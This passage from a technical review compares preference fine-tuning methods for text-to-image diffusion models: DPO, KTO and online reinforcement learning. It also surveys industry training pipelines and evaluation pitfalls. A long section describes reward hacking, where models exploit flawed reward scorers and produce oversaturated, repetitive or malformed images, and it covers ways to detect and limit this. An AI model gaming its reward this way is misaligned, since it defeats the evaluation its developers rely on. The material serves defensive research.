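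SPO has the highest average of any single method on SDXL and the lowest on Stable Diffusion v1.5, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another. On SDXL, SPO's image gets a higher CLIP score than the original model's only about a third of the time, which suggests that SPO makes images more attractive at the expense of following the prompt. cPGD's image gets the higher CLIP score in 62% to 65% of cases, so a developer who cares mostly about prompt following could reasonably prefer cPGD despite its lower average.

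The last two rows show that the methods can work together. Guidance from PGD or cPGD raised the average of every fine-tuned model that Jiang and colleagues tried.

The checkpoints for the other methods came from their developers and differ in training length, learning rate and compute. In the time PGD or cPGD takes to generate one image, a user could generate two or three with a Diffusion-DPO model and keep the one with the highest score, but the tables do not include that baseline. Some of the scoring models were also trained on the same data as the models they scored.

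A smaller test by the same team gives a fairer comparison, because it applies all the methods to SDXL with the same training data. With all of HPDv3, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.66 to 0.92 for DPO, 1.06 for PGD and 1.14 for cPGD. With a high-quality subset, the scores were 0.82, 0.87 and 1.03. The methods ranked in the same order both times, and all three did better with the larger dataset, which is more uneven in quality.

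The most carefully matched comparison of offline and online training is *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025), which gave DPO (offline) and GRPO (online) the same training data and reward models. DPO chose its pairs from as many images per prompt as GRPO used in a group. DPO did 11.5% better on average on T2I-CompBench, which resembled the training prompts, while GRPO did better on GenEval, where the prompts were less familiar. The result may not carry over to diffusion models, because the models tested generate images token by token, which let DPO use exact likelihoods.

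### What released models use

Ten technical reports on leading image models, published between April 2025 and April 2026, describe much the same training sequence. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), all ten models went through pre-training, further training on better data, supervised fine-tuning on a small curated set, and finally reinforcement learning. The survey uses "reinforcement learning" broadly and says the usual recipe combines DPO with GRPO. People often select the images for the supervised stage, so that stage is close to training on liked images.

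In their survey, Liu and colleagues rate reinforcement learning as less scalable than DPO because of its annotation costs and unstable training. Large developers have adopted reinforcement learning anyway, often after a cheaper offline stage.

Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) explains this order. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers used DPO for most of the preference training because it is efficient and works offline. Annotators chose the best and worst of several images for each prompt, or marked all of them as unsatisfactory. For some prompts, a reference image served as the winner. The developers then made finer corrections with a smaller round of GRPO, based on Flow-GRPO. The GenEval score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 over the two stages, with the largest gain in placing objects correctly (0.76 to 0.87).

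For the next version, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an adapted form of GRPO with several rewards. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. They trained one model to generate images and another to edit them, then distilled both into a single model. During distillation, the new model generates images and learns to match the relevant teacher's velocity at each step. It also learns the effect of classifier-free guidance, so it doesn't need a second prediction.

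The final model's Elo rating for image generation was 78 points higher than the base model's in an arena where people vote between anonymous images, which corresponds to winning about 61% of direct comparisons. The gain for editing was 93 points, or about 63%. Human votes on a finished system are better evidence than most automatic scores, but they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of distillation.

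Two of the team's choices made training more stable. Training on all 40 sampling steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations, so they trained on only some of the steps, mostly at high noise. They also used classifier-free guidance when generating images but not in the training loss. The images eventually collapsed when they used guidance in both, and when they used it in neither, rewards rose but the model forgot artistic styles and famous faces. The original DiffusionNFT paper also dropped guidance and did not report this forgetting, though its benchmarks probably would not have revealed it.

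Xu and colleagues also compared a reward model trained on scores from 1 to 5 for single images with one trained on pairs. Training with the score-based model gave images with finer texture and fewer artefacts. This supports judging images one at a time, but the evidence consists of example images, and the annotators followed different criteria for the scores and the pairs.

ByteDance follows a similar order with different algorithms. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) lists continued training, supervised fine-tuning, training on human feedback and prompt engineering. The reward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" to a question about the image, which is similar in form to the probability that a person likes the image. The reward model improved when it was enlarged from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters. *Seedream 4.0* (2025) keeps the same order but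 trains generation and editing together.

ByteDance's video model, *Seedance 1.0* (2025), uses reward backpropagation. Its developers run the sampler until the predicted clean video is good enough for the reward models to score, then train the model to raise the combined score directly. They found this more effective and efficient than DPO, PPO or GRPO. Alibaba's developers chose DPO and GRPO in the same year, so even well-funded teams have not settled on one algorithm.

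More recent releases also tend to use online training. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes online reinforcement learning with different rewards for generation and editing. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) uses OmniNFT, which, like DiffusionNFT, keeps a slowly changing copy of the model. It combines eight rewards for the picture, the sound and the match between them, and adds a KL penalty.

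Large developers do not usually use Diffusion-KTO or classifier guidance, but they can pay for comparisons and train strong reward models. Their choices are therefore a poor guide for a project that has only likes and dislikes.

### A choice for three cases

A developer with a few hundred binary labels should train a small classifier and leave the diffusion model unchanged, because fine-tuning on so few images would risk overfitting. The simplest way to use the classifier is to generate extra images and discard the ones it rejects. If so many images are faulty that this wastes too much computation, it is better to guide generation with the classifier, and the developer should then label some of the guided images too.

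Training on a few hundred binary labels works best for a fault that raters can recognise reliably. That is too few labels to learn general taste from scratch, and an existing reward model would probably predict it better. The developer should also set some labels aside for testing. Even 100 test images give only a rough estimate of how often the fault occurs. If ten are bad, the true rate is probably between 6% and 17%.

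Diffusion-KTO is a sensible first choice for a large log of likes and dislikes because it can use every label without needing pairs. Conditional fine-tuning is also worth trying on the same data. It scored lower in Li and colleagues' comparison, but it uses the ordinary denoising loss and leaves the strength of the conditioning adjustable.

The contents of the log could change this choice. If it records only likes, the remaining images are not necessarily dislikes, because many users never click. If an older model made the images, even the liked ones may be worse than what the current model produces, so the log is more useful for training a reward model to score new images. If the log contains liked and disliked images for the same prompt, the developer can pair them and use DPO, which has been tested on stronger models than Diffusion-KTO has. These pairs leave out ties, so they need a larger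 τ than coin-toss pairs to avoid an extreme target.

Online reinforcement learning is the best choice when there is a good reward model and compute to spare, after a round of DPO if suitable pairs already exist. Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT this way on two strong open models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. They selected 10,000 training prompts from real users' requests. An early run with unfiltered prompts deteriorated much faster. They then averaged the weights of the best models from two training stages. Xu and colleagues also filtered their prompts and kept only those for which the base model's images received clearly different rewards.

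Before starting such a run, the developer can test the reward model with soft best-of-N sampling, which has the same target distribution. The test takes perhaps 16 images per prompt and a few hundred human comparisons between the selected images and random ones. If people don't prefer the selected images, the developer should improve the reward model before training against it.

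## Detecting reward hacking and other failures

With every training method, the score can rise while the images get worse. The table lists the checks that detect this and related failures, in the order a team would run them.

| Stage | Check | Failure | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Let the reward model choose from ever larger pools of images | A reward model that is easy to exploit | The chosen images get worse as the pool grows |
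| During training | Compare images from fixed prompts and starting noise, and follow scorers that play no part in training | Reward hacking | Repeated styles, oversaturated colour, missing backgrounds, malformed objects |
| When choosing a checkpoint | Generate many images per prompt | Loss of diversity | The same face, layout or palette from different noise |
| After choosing one | Use unrelated scorers, then a blind human comparison | Circular evaluation | Related scorers report a large gain that people don't see |
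| Before release | Break results down by rater and by subject | Narrow or averaged preferences | One group's taste everywhere, or suggestive images for neutral prompts |

### Testing the reward model first

You can test a reward model before any training by using it to select images from a pool, and larger pools make the test harder. Kim and colleagues used pools of 16, 64 and 256 images. With BLIP-2, a general vision-language model, the selected images got worse as the pool grew. ImageReward did better but sometimes selected images that showed only part of the object. Passing this test is only partly reassuring, because selection can reveal only faults that already appear in the base model's images.

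*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test with 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible faults, such as a distorted object. The table shows how often each scorer rated the clean image higher, with ties counted as half.

| Scorer | What it judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Human preference | 68% |
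| UnifiedReward | Quality and match with the prompt | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of the requested objects | 58% |
| HPS | Human preference | 53% |
| DeQA | Image quality | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | Visual appeal | 42% |
| MANIQA | Image quality | 39% |

HPS and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic score and MANIQA did worse than guessing, so training a model to raise their scores could make such faults more common.

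### What hacking looks like during training

The signs of reward hacking depend on the reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that models trained on human-preference scores drifted towards a few recurring styles, colours and templates. Models trained on GenEval, the object-detection test, often produced the right objects but simplified or omitted the background, sometimes very early in the run.

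Hong and colleagues saw similar patterns in Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token instead of by diffusion. Training on HPS made colours vivid and then oversaturated, and several scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector gave plain scenes with the object in the centre. Every reward they tried also produced structural faults, including duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. In the worst cases that *ViPer* (2024) describes, the model produced the same high-scoring images whatever the prompt.

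Tracking scorers that are not used in training can give an early warning of reward hacking. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on its CLIP score. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen by 3.4% and HPS had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3% and HPS was down 2.8%. Stopping at step 200 would have kept almost half of the CLIP gain and avoided nearly all of the drop in HPS.

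Average scores can hide failures because large gains on some images can outweigh losses on others. Ba and colleagues therefore count how many images beat the baseline on every scorer and how many lose on every scorer. With their own method, 48% of images beat the baseline on both scorers in a two-scorer comparison, but only 17% beat it on all four scorers.

### Does a KL penalty prevent hacking?

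Studies report conflicting findings on the KL penalty. Liang and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but images from runs with and without it showed similar signs of hacking once the runs reached similar rewards. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how soon hacking appears. They judged the hacking by looking at images and gave no measurements of it.

Other experiments suggest that the penalty does more than delay hacking. Flow-GRPO runs reached the same GenEval score with or without it, but image quality was much lower without it. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6.0, then compared them on 12 other measures. DPOK, which has a KL penalty, beat DDPO, which has none, on 11 of the 12. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward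 Distillation* (2026) reports that DiffusionNFT produced fewer blank white backgrounds with an adaptive penalty, while rewards stayed high.

These results are inconclusive. The Flow-GRPO experiments measure quality with DeQA, which did not distinguish clean images from faulty ones in Hong and colleagues' test. DPOK and DDPO differ in more than the penalty, and DPOK's aesthetic score was slightly lower than DDPO's (5.96 against 6.00).

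*GARDO* (2025) points out that the KL-penalised optimum favours images that the reward model scores higher, even when those scores are wrong. Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often. People like the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.7, but the reward model gives them 0.9 and 0.7. The optimal model then produces the worse image 7.4 times as often as the better one at τ = 0.1, and 1.2 times as often at τ = 1. Strengthening the penalty by raising τ brings this ratio closer to 1 but never below it.

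The penalty protects qualities that the reward does not measure. If the reward comes from a detector that only counts objects, removing the background earns no extra reward to offset the penalty. But if a reward model overrates vivid colour, adding saturation raises the reward, which can outweigh the penalty. This difference could explain part of the disagreement, though Liang and colleagues do not distinguish between rewards in this way.

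The penalty can also limit how much the model improves. *iADD* (2026) found that a DPOK-style penalty made training more robust to hacking but gave a worse balance of reward and diversity than its own method without a penalty.

### Remedies that change the reward

Combining several rewards makes hacking harder, because a shortcut that raises one score may lower another. Liang and colleagues found that adding HPS to the GenEval reward kept the requested objects and brought back richer backgrounds. This delayed hacking but did not prevent it, so they still recommend stopping training early.

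Combining rewards slowed progress on each one. After 300 iterations, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.98 on GenEval when trained on that reward alone, and 0.92 when trained on GenEval, CLIP and HPSv2.1 together. Its HPSv2.1 score was 0.36 when trained on HPSv2.1 alone and 0.31 with all three. Some of this difference arises because the three rewards had to share the 300 iterations.

Ba and colleagues argue that using a single target score for all prompts causes reward hacking, because good images for some prompts can't reach that score. They instead generate several images per prompt, keep those that no other image beats on every reward, and use their scores as the target for that prompt. They also use GPT-4o to detect early signs of collapse, remove the reward responsible and return training to an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons.

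A team can also add a reward that penalises a known fault. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to refine the instructions for a vision-language model that checks images for unrealistic artefacts. This model rated the clean image higher in 80% of their pairs. Adding it to HPS and the object detector raised realism on WISE, an image-generation benchmark, from 0.48 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52. Ban and colleagues likewise penalise hacking behaviours they have observed. They also randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of images while training their Arena reward model, to make it less sensitive to such properties.

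Reward smoothing targets a different weakness, in which a tiny change to an image greatly raises its score. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace the reward with its lowest value among nearby images:

R_smooth(x_0, c) = min R(x_0 + δ, c), with ‖δ‖ < ρ

The method takes one small step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest and uses the reward's gradient at that point. It also makes a similar small change to the diffusion model's weights. The reward model needs no retraining, but it must be differentiable.

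The next table shows their results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the HPS prompts. Training used HPSv2, so PickScore and ImageReward are the held-out scorers. ReFL, like AlignProp, trains with the gradient of the reward.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp with smoothing | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
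| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| ReFL with smoothing | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

Without smoothing, AlignProp raised its training score while PickScore fell, a typical sign of reward hacking. Smoothing reversed that fall. However, ReFL without smoothing beat AlignProp with smoothing on all three scores, so the largest gain came from improving a weak baseline. On Stable Diffusion 3, smoothing raised ReFL's PickScore only from 22.37 to 22.41. For a third method, DRTune, the paper gives the ImageReward score with smoothing as 1.45 in a table and 0.90 in the text.

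Confidence-aware rewards lower an image's score when the reward model scores it about as highly for similar prompts. Kim and colleagues use a formula from Lee and colleagues' prompt-classification task as the reward. The formula compares the image's score for the real prompt with its scores for altered versions. If an image scores 2 for "two dogs" and also 2 for each of nine altered prompts, the new reward is 0.10. If the altered prompts score 0, it is 0.45 with the formula's T set to 1. For some prompts, the method also subtracts a penalty when two reward models disagree.

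Three annotators compared 60 sets of four images from the fine-tuned models. With reward-weighted training, the confidence-aware reward had about twice as many wins for matching the prompt, and image quality was similar. With reinforcement learning, the gain in prompt matching was larger, but image quality fell. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because the labels they used to tune the reward mainly concerned prompt matching.

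### Loss of diversity

A model can lose variety while each image still looks good. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose images share the same identity, style, layout and tone even when the prompts differ. A team should therefore check both many images for one prompt and one image for each of many prompts.

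Two common measures are LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look, and the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. But visual noise can raise LPIPS, and the Inception Score can be high even when a model draws every dog in the same pose.

Diversity comparisons need a common reward level, because a model that has barely trained keeps most of its original variety. *iADD* measures diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. Yan and colleagues compared models with similar aesthetic scores:

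| Model | Aesthetic score | LPIPS | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.51 | 0.646 | 30.3 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.601 | 26.2 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.643 | 28.2 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.517 | 26.0 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.653 | 29.8 |

SGPO, the paper's own method, applies the preference reward only in the middle of denoising, where it also encourages exploration, and pulls the last steps towards the original model's output. It nearly preserved the original diversity at this reward level, but quality fell somewhat once the aesthetic score passed about 7.

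### Circular evaluation

PickScore was trained on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic. If a developer fine-tunes a diffusion model on the same choices, a high PickScore mostly shows that the model has learned the same preferences as PickScore. The score can't reveal biases or mistakes in the data, because they affect both models.

A held-out scorer should be learned from different human judgements than the model being tested and, ideally, use a different network. HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic score all build on CLIP, so they may share weaknesses, whereas ImageReward builds on BLIP. Held-out scorers also lose their independence if the team repeatedly uses them to choose checkpoints, so it is best to keep one scorer and one set of prompts unused until the end.

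The final check is a human comparison on new prompts. Raters should see the images in random order without knowing which model made them, and nobody should select the best images beforehand.

Distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level takes about 1,050 independent choices for a 90% chance of detection, using Wilson Lee's formula of 2.63/δ² with δ = 0.05. An 80% chance takes about 780.

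| Choices | Observed win rate needed for significance | Chance of detecting a true 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.8% | 17% |
| 200 | 56.9% | 29% |
| 385 | 55.0% | 50% |
| 783 | 53.5% | 80% |
| 1,047 | 53.0% | 90% |

With 385 choices, an observed win rate of 55% just reaches significance, but a study of that size would fail to detect a true win rate of 55% half the time. If a fifth of the comparisons end in ties that the team discards, the team needs about 1,310 comparisons to get 1,047 choices.

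Votes on the same pair of images are correlated. With five raters per pair and a correlation of 0.3, the required number of votes grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 2,300. Collecting one vote on each of many prompts therefore uses raters' time better. Many published studies are much smaller. Kim and Sim used 17 evaluators and acknowledge that their study lacks the statistical power for firm conclusions.

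### Whose preferences the model learns

A large comparison can still mislead if the raters or prompts don't represent the people who will use the model. Pick-a-Pic, for example, came from people who chose to use a web app. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that such datasets typically record little about raters beyond an ID. A developer therefore can't easily check whether the raters were representative or reweight them to match another population.

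Pick-a-Pic also contains sexually suggestive material. If users who asked for it preferred the more revealing image, training could carry that preference over to ordinary prompts. A team can test for this by generating images before and after training from neutral prompts, such as "a nurse at work", and having people compare how suggestive they are. A nudity detector alone is not enough, since it can miss suggestive poses.

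Averaging causes a different problem when people disagree. Suppose 60% of raters choose a vivid image over a muted one nine times out of ten, and the other 40% choose the muted one nine times out of ten. The vivid image wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of all comparisons. If the reference model produces both equally often, DPO's optimal model produces the vivid one 58% of the time at τ = 1 and 96% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the raters who prefer the muted style would get it only 4% of the time, even though the reward model predicts the overall win rate exactly.

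Personalised preference fine-tuning gives the diffusion model information about the user as an input. For each user, Dang and colleagues show a vision-language model four pairs of images with the user's choices and extract an internal representation u. They add layers that feed u into Stable Cascade, a text-to-image model, and train only those layers on Pick-a-Pic with the Diffusion-DPO loss. The reference model does not receive u. Because u comes from examples rather than a user ID, the method also works for new users.

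The representation contains information about individual users. A classifier that used it to identify one of 300 users had the right person among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance.

In a test with simulated users, each user's choices followed one of three automatic scorers. The table compares the personalised model, asked to match each scorer's preferences in turn, with models trained in other ways.

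| Model | CLIP | Aesthetic score | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| Diffusion-DPO, one model for all | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
| Personalised model | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| Diffusion-DPO, one model per scorer | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

The personalised model achieved 54% to 77% of the gain from training a separate model for each scorer. Users could also blend the three tastes during sampling.

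With only four example pairs per new user, the personalized model's images beat Stable Cascade's in 76% of comparisons on average. GPT-4o, rather than the users themselves, judged which image better fit each real user's preferences. Stable Cascade had received none of this preference training, so the 76% includes general improvements that most people would like as well as any personal ones.

Training a separate model for each person would take a lot of compute, and *ViPer* found that it was prone to reward hacking and loss of diversity. *Premier* (2026) instead represents a new user as a weighted combination of users from the training data and learns only the weights. This is more stable when the user has given few examples, but it may work poorly for people whose tastes don't resemble any combination of the training users' tastes.
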